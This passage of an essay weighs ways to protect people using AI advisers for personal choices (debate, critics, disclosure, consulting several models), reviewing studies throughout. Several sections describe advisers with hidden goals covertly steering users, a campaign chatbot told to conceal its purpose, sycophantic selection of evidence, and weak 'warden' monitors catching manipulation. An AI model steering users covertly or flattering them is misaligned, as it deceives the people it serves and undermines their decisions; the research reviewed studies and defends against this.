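This matters more for reflection than for most factual questions, because Ruth is both the judge and the main witness. Much of her evidence about what to do comes from her own memories and feelings, such as how she felt on the Sundays she spent with her mother, or how often she has thought about leaving her job anyway. An advocate that asks her to recall the happiest of those Sundays may change her later account of how she felt. Two opposing advocates might cancel out each other's influence, or they might leave her less sure of what she felt to begin with. We can't tell from the studies which would happen, because each witness met only one lawyer, but they do suggest that someone neutral should ask the first questions.

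### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In the conspiracy experiments reported in *Just the Facts*, the AI system had about as much effect without an instruction to persuade as with one. This counts against the argument that an even-handed adviser should have little influence because it isn't trying to persuade anyone.

With 127 people in the informing group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference between the groups only if it was at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the 10.9-point fall in belief in the persuading group. They could have missed a moderate advantage for the persuading version. But analysis of the systems' messages also suggests that persuasive manner contributed little. The informing version did much less to build rapport and find common ground, but it rebutted people's claims about as often as the persuading version did.

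The informing version wasn't even-handed either, since it argued only against the belief. For most conspiracy theories, the evidence roughly warrants that one-sidedness, so the large effect may be entirely deserved. In Ruth's case, an adviser could use the same neutral tone while selecting facts that favor leaving, and she couldn't detect the bias from the tone. A direct test would give two groups neutral-sounding advisers, one with a hidden lean toward leaving and the other toward staying, and then measure how far apart the groups ended up. *Just the Facts* contains no such comparison.

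In a second experiment, some people received a single message tailored to their belief instead of having a conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of the effect of the full dialogue. If advice on personal decisions works similarly, most of an adviser's influence on Ruth could come from its first answer, before she has objected to anything.

Defenders of a neutral adviser should therefore argue that its influence follows the merits, rather than that it has little influence. That claim is harder to verify, and *Deflecting the Value Compass* gives some reason to doubt it, since three chatbots instructed never to recommend anything all nudged people's stated values in a similar direction.

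### Telling people that the adviser has a side

If the danger is an adviser with a hidden agenda, revealing the agenda might be enough without adding a second system. In Milgrom and Roberts's theory, a listener who knows the adviser's motive can sometimes infer what the adviser has left out.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested disclosure on 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label marking the chatbot's content as AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its purpose.

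The plain AI label probably failed because nearly everyone in all three groups already knew they had been talking to an AI system. People who had read the instructions also reported arguing back more in their heads, which may help explain the smaller shift. Tomaino's participants argued less when they thought they were dealing with a machine, so revealing a machine's purpose might restore some of that resistance.

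*Just the Facts*, however, reports that belief still fell by 9.1 points in a group told in advance that the AI system would try to change their minds. The researchers estimate at most a 3% chance that the warning halved the effect. The results may differ partly because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed a campaign and an order to hide its aim, which is more alarming than a plain warning that someone will disagree with you. Opinions about policy may also depend less on facts than beliefs about conspiracies do, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had chosen issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. So disclosure probably won't always halve persuasion.

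Even a disclosure that works does only part of what an opponent can do. If Ruth learns from a label that an adviser is biased towards her leaving, she has reason to trust its six favourable facts a bit less, although all of them are true. But the label gives her no new information about her choice, whereas an opponent would tell her the four facts the adviser left out. A label may still be better than an opponent that invents things.

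Disclosure also depends on someone knowing the agenda and reporting it honestly. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making disclosures binding and open to audit. That could work for a campaign's instructions, which somebody wrote down. It's less promising for a bias that a model acquired in training, because the developer may not know about it.

### Adding a critic

A critic comments on what the first system has told Ruth but doesn't have to argue the opposite. It can raise the four missing facts if they matter and say nothing if the advice is good.

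Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tried this with 120 people. Each person made four decisions after talking with an AI adviser: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal that conflicted with the person's interests. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker AI model that read the conversation and could send them private advice when it detected signs of manipulation. It couldn't block or alter the adviser's messages.

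People made the choice that the adviser was secretly steering them toward 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it, a large drop of 35 points. Some people would have made that choice anyway, so neither percentage measures how many people the adviser swayed. The drop ranged from 45 points for the investment to 19 for the hiring decision, where it was not statistically significant.

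The warden also interfered with good advice. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring conversations, the warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment conversations, it treated honest advice to seek the best expected return as possible manipulation, and reinforced some people's worries about the worst case.

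Both errors would be a problem for Ruth. A conversation about her mother and her job is almost all trade-offs, so a critic like this might interrupt constantly. A critic that focuses on worst cases might also favour keeping the job, because that choice is easier to reverse. Wachowiak and colleagues recognise that a warden can have its own biases. Participants rated the warden in their study 3.9 out of 5 for trust on average, but approval is weak evidence here too.

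Whether the protection is worth the interference depends on how common bad advisers are. Let p be the share of conversations in which the adviser has a hidden goal, and suppose that preventing one success for such an adviser is worth as much as losing one good decision. The warden then helps on balance if

35p > 8.6(1 − p),

which is true when p is greater than about 20%. If being steered is five times as bad as missing good advice, the threshold falls to about 5%. These figures are rough, since they come from four artificial decisions and a small sample. But the share of ordinary conversations with a hidden goal is probably lower than either threshold. It would make more sense for Ruth to use a warden with the care home's chatbot than to leave it on all the time.

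A critic doesn't seem to need to be as capable as the system it watches. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, which used AI models in place of the human participants, advisers with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time. A weak warden reduced this to 13.5% and a strong one to 10.8%. The wardens' interference with honest advisers was worse in the simulations, at 14.8 points, so the benefit and harm would balance there if about 40% of advisers had a hidden goal.

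None of this shows whether a critic is better or worse than an opponent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer, though its judges were AI models too. A strong model answered programming problems and logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In the first arrangement, the strong model defended its answer alone. In the second, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and the two then exchanged arguments. The first arrangement is a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy, because the single adviser defended an answer it had chosen.

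Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, raising the judge's score by about 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, without rejecting many more right ones. The critic's opening statement produced the whole improvement. When the researchers left out the later exchanges, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases.

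In Irving and colleagues' theory, each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions, so it's surprising that the later turns added nothing. The tasks may explain this. A judge can often check an objection to a computer program directly, for example by working through an input on which the program fails. Once the critic has named that input, there is little left to argue about. Longer exchanges might still help when checking an objection takes several steps. They might also help in training models, which the experiment did not cover.

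In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections rather than check them. In one pairing, the judge did its own checking in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic and at most 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks and the judge verifies what it says.

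Ruth could meet the second condition for part of her decision. If a critic objects that her employer's unpaid leave lasts one year, not two, she can look it up. But she can't look up whether she would come to resent her mother, so if the critic says she would, she can only decide how much to trust it.

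## The case for consulting several different models without assigned sides

Ruth could also put her question to three assistants from three different companies and compare the answers. Nobody tells them which side to take, and none is rewarded if she follows its advice. One might recommend leaving her job, another staying, and the third might ask why her brother isn't helping. Each can suggest a third option, as a single even-handed adviser could, but Ruth no longer depends on one company's system.

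Separate advisers don't answer each other as advocates do, so a bad argument may go unchallenged unless another model happens to raise the same point. The advisers also lack the losing side's incentive to keep searching, which made partisans with weak cases search harder in Lind and colleagues' experiment.

### What unplanned disagreement reveals

Two assigned advocates will disagree however clear the case is, so Ruth learns nothing from their disagreement. She can learn from whether models agree when they choose their own answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three models has an 80% chance of recommending the option that best fits her values, that their mistakes are independent, and that she starts with even odds. If all three recommend leaving, the odds that leaving is best are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If they split two to one for leaving, the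 odds are 4 to 1, or 80%, the same as if she had asked only one model. If she always followed the majority, she would choose the best option about 90% of the time.

Following the majority also limits one company's influence over Ruth's choice. Suppose one of the three companies fixes its model's recommendation in advance. If Ruth followed only that model, the company would decide her choice, a swing of 100 points. If she follows the majority, the fixed answer matters only when the other two models disagree, which happens 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, so the swing falls to 32 points.

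Both calculations assume that the models make mistakes independently. If the three models always made the same mistakes, a unanimous answer would be no more reliable than a single one, and its chance of being right would be 80% instead of 98%. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Slants that cancel out

Models from different developers seem to lean in different directions. Buyl and colleagues tested 19 models and found that they systematically reflected the ideological profiles of their creators (cited in Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*).

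Ghosh and colleagues themselves want chatbots to show several characters at once, such as a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. This might make Ruth think harder, because she would have no finished answer to accept. But the same model would typically play all four characters, so they could easily share any slant its developer gave it. Several voices can also influence people more than one does. In an experiment that Ghosh and colleagues describe, a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions on contested topics more than a single agent did.

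The most developed theory of how slants might cancel out comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They imagine a user who consults several AI systems, each with goals somewhat different from hers. Their main condition is that some weighted combination of the systems' goals comes close to the user's own:

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

Here u is how good an outcome is for the user, each U is how good it is for one AI system or its maker, the weights w can't be negative, and c is a constant.

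Suppose Ruth values leaving her job at 6 and staying, which means paying for care, at 4. A care-home chain's chatbot scores both options as she does, except that it adds 3 points to staying, so its scores are 6 and 7. A chatbot from a company that sells equipment to home carers subtracts 3 points from staying, so its scores are 6 and 1. The average of the two is 6 and 4, which matches Ruth's own values. If both chatbots came from care-home chains, every weighted average would favour staying, and consulting the second would not help.

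When the condition holds, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can serve the user about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser would. In their first result, this happens whenever such an adviser could have led her to her best choice. The result covers every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no company could gain by changing how its system talks. The systems can share the user's interests in most respects, as long as their biases roughly offset each other, so they don't have to be complete opponents as debaters do.

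The first result assumes that the user knows how each system behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her, which Ruth can't do. A second result allows for a less strategic user, who reports what she currently expects from each option and sometimes chooses imperfectly, but it assumes that the AI systems can teach her roughly how good every option is.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether the required combination of goals is likely to exist. They used a language model with one prompt to stand in for a person and rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for imperfect AI systems. The best weighted mix of these systems matched the "person" substantially better than the best single system did, and the same was true with real people's survey answers. But they already had the person's ratings when they looked for the best mix, whereas Ruth is consulting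 the models because she doesn't yet know her own.

### Real dissent and devil's advocates

Mill thought that students should hear arguments from people who believe them. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a similar idea with small groups. She describes two of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two of the others agreed. Depending on the group, the fourth member also agreed, argued for a high sum out of conviction, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the messages, so the real dissenter and the devil's advocate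 used identical arguments.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original view.

Nemeth and colleagues published a second experiment in 2001, in which groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. It tested three kinds of devil's advocate, all of whom had been asked to play the part. Participants knew that one privately agreed with the majority and that another sincerely believed what she was arguing, but they didn't know what the third believed. A real dissenter with the same script led people to suggest significantly more or better solutions, but none of the devil's advocates did, including the sincere one.

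Nemeth's explanation is that people think differently when they know someone is playing a role, partly because they can't hope to change a role-player's mind. This weakens the case for assigned advocates. If Ruth already leans toward leaving and knows that a model was instructed to argue for staying, its arguments might only make her rehearse her reasons for leaving.

It isn't clear that people react to AI advocates this way. Tomaino's participants also saw little point in trying to persuade a machine, and they became easier to persuade. The results may differ because Nemeth's participants had two allies in the group, while Tomaino's were alone with the chatbot, as Ruth would be.

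Removing the instruction to disagree might not make a model a real dissenter either. The effect Nemeth found seems to depend on people believing that the dissenter means it, and many people doubt that AI can hold an opinion at all. The calculation with three models may still work without this psychological benefit. The experiments also measured how people thought and how many solutions they found. Nemeth argues that dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, but this doesn't show that dissent leads people to the right decision.

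### Comparing, blending and merging answers

Commercial products already offer a simple form of model pluralism. Model Council, an early-access feature in Microsoft's Copilot research tool, gives the same question to one of OpenAI's GPT models and one of Anthropic's Claude models, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. A separate "judge" model writes the summary, according to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* on Microsoft's blog (gauravanand, 2026). If Ruth reads only the summary, a single model again determines how strong each case looks.

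In Critique, the tool's default setting, one model writes a draft and another reviews and improves it. The reader gets a single report and doesn't see where the two models differed. In the blog post's benchmark results, Critique beat the single-model version on accuracy and depth. The post gives no benchmark results for Model Council.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a similar free program. As he describes it in Language Log's *LLM Council*, several companies' models answer a question, then review and rank each other's answers, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. This is convenient for someone who wants one answer, but Ruth would probably learn more from the separate answers, especially if one mentioned her brother and the final response did not.

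Another approach is to build models that speak for different communities. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), researchers trained six small models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right, and connected them to a larger model. The system works in three ways:

- The larger model can summarise comments from all six, so that the reader sees a range of reasonable views.
- It can choose the comment that best fits a value or background the user has named, and answer from that perspective.
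- It can estimate how a population would answer, by weighting each community's likely answers by the community's size.

Responses from the first method covered more of the values relevant to a situation than those from the strongest alternative, by 27.8% with one main model and 50.3% with another. Simply telling a model to reflect diverse values often produced a stiff "on one hand, on the other" reply. The design also lets developers add a small model for a community that the others represent badly.

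But the six small models all started as copies of the same model, and one larger model still does the summarising. The evaluation measured how well the answers reflected different views, not whether readers made better decisions. The third method is also of limited use for a personal choice. If Ruth learned from it that 62% of people would leave their jobs, she would know something about other people but little about her own values.

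A different kind of system starts with disagreement among people and drafts a statement they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, describes how the system works. Each person writes an opinion, and one model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice election using those predicted rankings picks the winner. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in the same way.

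*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. The participants' views also moved closer together. The first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, and those written after the criticisms gave the minority somewhat more than its proportional weight.

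Ruth could use something like this with her family. If her mother and brother each wrote down what they wanted, her brother's help would almost certainly come up. Her mother might refuse, though. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join discussions run with AI, particularly if they were sceptical of it. Agreement is also a doubtful goal for reflection. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with letting people reason together freely. A statement everyone accepts could settle the family's argument while hiding that Ruth dreads giving up her work.

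The model that writes the statement can also add its own slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several popular families systematically pushed texts on contested topics in particular directions when drafting or improving them. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further than Tessler and colleagues and has AI representatives deliberate for people, because reading and replying takes so much attention. That may suit a public consultation, but Ruth wants to do the thinking herself.

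### When the models confer

Models could discuss a question and revise their answers instead of answering separately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with panels of AI judges. Each judge read a debate about a little-known scientific or technical development and chose between a true and a false statement. The judges then exchanged arguments and answered again. Beforehand, the researchers had prompted some judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and the others to hold a mistaken one. Panels of seven always began with a four-to-three split, and each side had the majority equally often.

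| Panel of seven judges | Correct before conferring | Correct after conferring |
|---|---|---|
| Different models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Copies of one Anthropic model | 50.9% | 48.1% |

The gain in the mixed panels was statistically significant, as was the 8.9-point difference between that gain and the small loss in the other panels. The loss itself was not significant. Panels of three showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. Enlarging a panel from three to seven did not reliably improve its final accuracy.

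Carro and colleagues attribute the difference to conformity, the tendency of judges to adopt the majority's view. In panels of three judges that all used the same model, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

This would be harmless if the majority were usually right, but the researchers arranged for it to be wrong half the time. In seven-judge panels of a single model, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so conferring corrected minority judges more often than it misled them.

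But the researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic identities, so the variety of models may not explain the whole improvement. And although people judged debates elsewhere in the study, and did better afterwards, every judge in these panels was an AI model prompted to hold a particular belief. The results are therefore better evidence about how to organise a group of models than about how Ruth would respond to such a group.

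Models give in to a group in other experiments too. In *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025), GPT-4o clearly conformed when eight simulated colleagues disagreed with its choice of job candidate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had AI agents replay discussions that groups of people had held, and the agents agreed unanimously far more often than the people had. If Ruth wants to treat agreement among models as evidence, she should get each one's answer before it sees the others'.

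People can also conform to a group of machines. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that groups with a high share of AI agents converged strongly, and that people resisted AI-generated expressions least in those groups. Even one dissenter may weaken this effect. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenge frees people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong. This is another reason for summaries of the models' answers to include a lone dissenting answer.

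### Picking the answer one likes

Given three answers, Ruth may follow the one she already agreed with. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which AI advice raised people's certainty more when it matched their first judgment, and says people may discount advice that contradicts it. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people trusted overly agreeable models more and rated them higher.

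This weakens another of Collina and colleagues' results. They prove that if some mix of the systems' goals approximates a user's own, she can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser by trying all the systems and keeping the one that leads to the best outcomes for her. But if people instead keep the system they most enjoy talking to, companies will compete to be agreeable.

All three models might also give Ruth the answer she wants. In experiments reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the AI gave people 63% more arguments for the option they already leaned toward than against it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this can mislead even a careful reasoner. If a chatbot selects evidence to fit a user's beliefs and she treats it as an impartial sample, she becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

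Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that leaving is best, and tells three models so. Each gives her a reason for leaving that would double the odds if it came from an impartial source. If she treats all three as impartial, her odds rise from 1.5:1 to 12:1, or about 92%. But if each model would have found an equally good reason for whatever she leaned toward, she has learned nothing and should still be at 60%. Using models from different companies doesn't help, because the shared bias comes from what Ruth told them.

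The evidence on agreeable AI comes mostly from people using one AI adviser at a time, so it can only suggest how they would choose among several. Ruth can reduce the problem by not saying which way she leans, though an assistant that remembers her earlier chats may be able to guess. An advocate instructed to argue for staying would do so whatever she had told it.

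## How people judge when two AI systems argue instead of one

An advocate told to argue for staying would give Ruth arguments that an agreeable assistant might leave out. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people reach better conclusions after hearing two opposing advocates. They have nearly always used factual questions so they can check who was right.

### Debates about short stories

The first experiments used difficult multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to stand in for AI systems. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and both quoted short passages as evidence. Then 194 people chose between the two answers, with only 90 seconds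 to look at the story. Sometimes they had the story alone, sometimes the story and the quotations, and sometimes the story, the quotations and the arguments. They did best with the quotations and no arguments.

The two arguments did not respond to each other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the wrong one. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added written rebuttals. They also kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot and allowed them up to five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The arguments also didn't help when the scoring encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

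In both experiments, judges could read the story, so they may not have needed anyone to argue about it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and 12 were on New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

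Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, where a single person argued for a randomly assigned answer. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence.

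When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with OpenAI's GPT-4, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 was then so poor at defending falsehoods that its arguments as a consultant backfired. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

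AI debaters improved quickly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive. Again the judges couldn't see the story. The 21 judges, trained and selected from a group of 30, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. On a separate batch of questions, people with no help were right 60% of the time.

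Judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. This is a little surprising, since questions let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. The result also gives some reason to doubt that Ruth's freedom to interrupt would protect her much, though people know better what to ask about their own lives than about a story they haven't read.

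Judges in these experiments seem to have depended heavily on evidence that could be checked. Most of those who answered a questionnaire from Khan and colleagues said they relied mainly on the quotations, which the software compared with the story. In two thirds of the debates that ended in a mistake, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct. Ruth's advocates could give her verified quotations from her employer's leave policy, but they have no text to quote on whether she would miss her work.

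The judges in these experiments also started with little reason to prefer either answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. But most people who ask for advice about their beliefs or values already lean one way.

### People who already have a view

Rahman and colleagues designed their COVID-19 experiment for such people. From a pool of 650, they chose 34 who held mainstream scientific views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These 68 judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies about specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each session took about 11 minutes. The judges said whether they thought the claim was true before hearing any argument, and again at the end.

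| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was largest among people with mainstream views, who finished 15.2 points higher with debate. As the table shows, the lead was so large because this group did badly with a lone consultant; they gained no more from debate than the sceptics did. Sceptics finished 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, which was not a statistically significant difference. The contrast between the groups may also be due to chance, since it was not significant (p = 0.13) in a statistical model that allowed for the same people judging several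 claims.

The most worrying result for reflection is a harmful reversal, in which someone starts with the right answer and leaves with the wrong one. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics showed no reliable difference. But the consultancy figure combines consultants who argued for the truth with consultants who argued for a falsehood. The published counts for mainstream judges allow us to separate them:

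| What the judge heard | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the truth | 9% | 78% |
| A debate | 13% | 43% |
| A consultant arguing for the falsehood | 61% | 9% |

People who started with the right answer kept it nearly as often after a debate as after hearing a truthful consultant, and far more often than after hearing a consultant that argued for the wrong answer. Debate corrected only about half as many mistakes as the truthful consultant did, presumably because the other advocate gave people reasons to keep their wrong answer. Someone who starts out right therefore benefits more from debate than someone who starts out wrong, and Ruth doesn't know whether she started out right.

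People were also more realistic about their own judgment after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises people for being confident and wrong, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and clearly worse after consultancies.

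### A second test, with unfamiliar topics

Most people already had opinions about COVID-19 by the time of that experiment. Carro and colleagues instead chose topics on which people's beliefs were likely to be weaker, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror" molecules. About half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, before and after hearing the arguments. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued the debates, and one copy acted as the consultant. Each participant judged only one topic, so nobody could learn from earlier debates.

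The study had 507 participants across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy condition.

The debate group gained 16 points, but it started at 41%, so even a debate that only confused people into guessing would have raised its score to about 50%. Comparing the final scores is fairer. Debate led by about nine points, but with groups of this size, that gap could easily be chance. The debate group's final 57.6% isn't far from guessing either, since 92 coin flips would come up at least 57.6% heads about 9% of the time.

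The way individuals changed their answers counts against that explanation. Of the 38 people who had the right answer before the debate, only 4 abandoned it, whereas about 19 would have done so if they had been guessing. Of the 54 who started out wrong, 19 switched. In the consultancy group, 18 of the 41 people who were right changed their answer, as did 16 of the 39 who were wrong. Debate therefore made people with wrong answers more likely to change them than people with right ones, while consultancy led both to change their answers at about the same rate.

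People in two other conditions also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one condition and only 4 in the other. Across all three conditions, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of the benefit than the 16 points in the main condition, because it is based on more data.

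People's average confidence rose by 10 points after a debate and by 16 points after a consultancy, even though the consultancy had not made them more accurate. Feeling surer after talking to a single persuasive adviser is therefore poor evidence of having learned anything.

Carro and colleagues also formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time after the debate, up from 43.1% before. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. So Ruth might ask her brother and a friend to read the same two cases and tell her separately which they found stronger. They would be more useful for judging the facts than for telling her what she values.

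In all four studies, the main comparison favours debate by a similar amount:

| Experiment | Advocates | Correct beforehand or without help | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Near 50% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

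The lead is nine or ten points each time, but people ended up much less accurate in the last two experiments. It is hard to say why because those experiments differed from the earlier ones in several ways. They covered real-world topics on which people could already hold beliefs, used less practised judges, and had no short story that software could check quotations against.

### The swing of a lone consultant

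Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, so their results allow us to calculate the swing of a single AI adviser on real people. The consultant argued for the truth in 218 sessions, and the judge ended up right in 183 of them, or 83.9%. It argued for the falsehood in 230 sessions, and the judge ended up right in 86, or 37.4%. Therefore:

swing = 83.9% − 37.4% = 46.5 percentage points

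Judges in these two sets of sessions started out about equally accurate, at 62% and 61%. The truthful consultant raised accuracy by 22 points and the false one lowered it by 24. These effects nearly cancel out when averaged, so consultancy appears to have changed accuracy by only 1.4 points.

The swing was about 57 points for people with mainstream views and 35 for sceptics. Sceptics may have been more used to doubting confident statements about COVID-19, or the difference may be partly chance. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, which implies a swing of nearly 30 points if consultants argued for the right and wrong answers equally often.

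Debate has no directly equivalent figure, because everyone in a debate hears both cases. The nearest equivalent has two advocates, X and Y, exchange sides:

swing in a debate = P(choose A when X argues A and Y argues B) − P(choose A when Y argues A and X argues B)

In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, X and Y were copies of the same model. Swapping identical advocates changes nothing, so this figure would be close to zero even if judges were very easy to manipulate. A more useful test would give X an advantage, such as a better model, more facts or secret instructions from someone with a stake in the outcome, and have it argue each side in turn. A result well below 46 points would be good evidence that an opponent reduces how far an advocate can steer judges. None of these experiments reports such a figure for human judges.

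There is some evidence about what happens when both advocates become more persuasive, but it comes from AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate when a consultant, a single AI arguing alone, was more persuasive, whereas they became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested for the same pattern on a wider range of questions and found a much weaker benefit. If people respond similarly, the case for having an opponent gets stronger as AI systems become more persuasive, mainly because a consultant becomes more dangerous.

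### How good would a single adviser have to be?

A lone consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, and Kenton and colleagues say themselves that it is probably a weak baseline. The results from Rahman and colleagues give a rough idea of how reliable a single adviser would have to be to do better than debate. If it argues for the truth in a share r of cases, and people respond as they did in the experiment, then

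accuracy = 37.4% + 46.5% × r

This equals debate's 70.1% accuracy when r is about 0.70. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would be right about 79% of the time, nine points more than with debate. The calculation probably overstates the adviser's benefit, because the questions it gets wrong are likely to be hard ones, where people will also find it harder to notice the mistake. But people who knew that an adviser was usually right might follow it more often than these judges did, which would raise their accuracy further.

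Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this, with AI models as judges. In their "open consultancy" setup, the adviser argues for the answer it rates as correct. The adviser chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a text that only it could read, 84% of questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions that included images. For comparison, they ran debates in which one debater chose its answer the same way and an opponent argued for the other answer.

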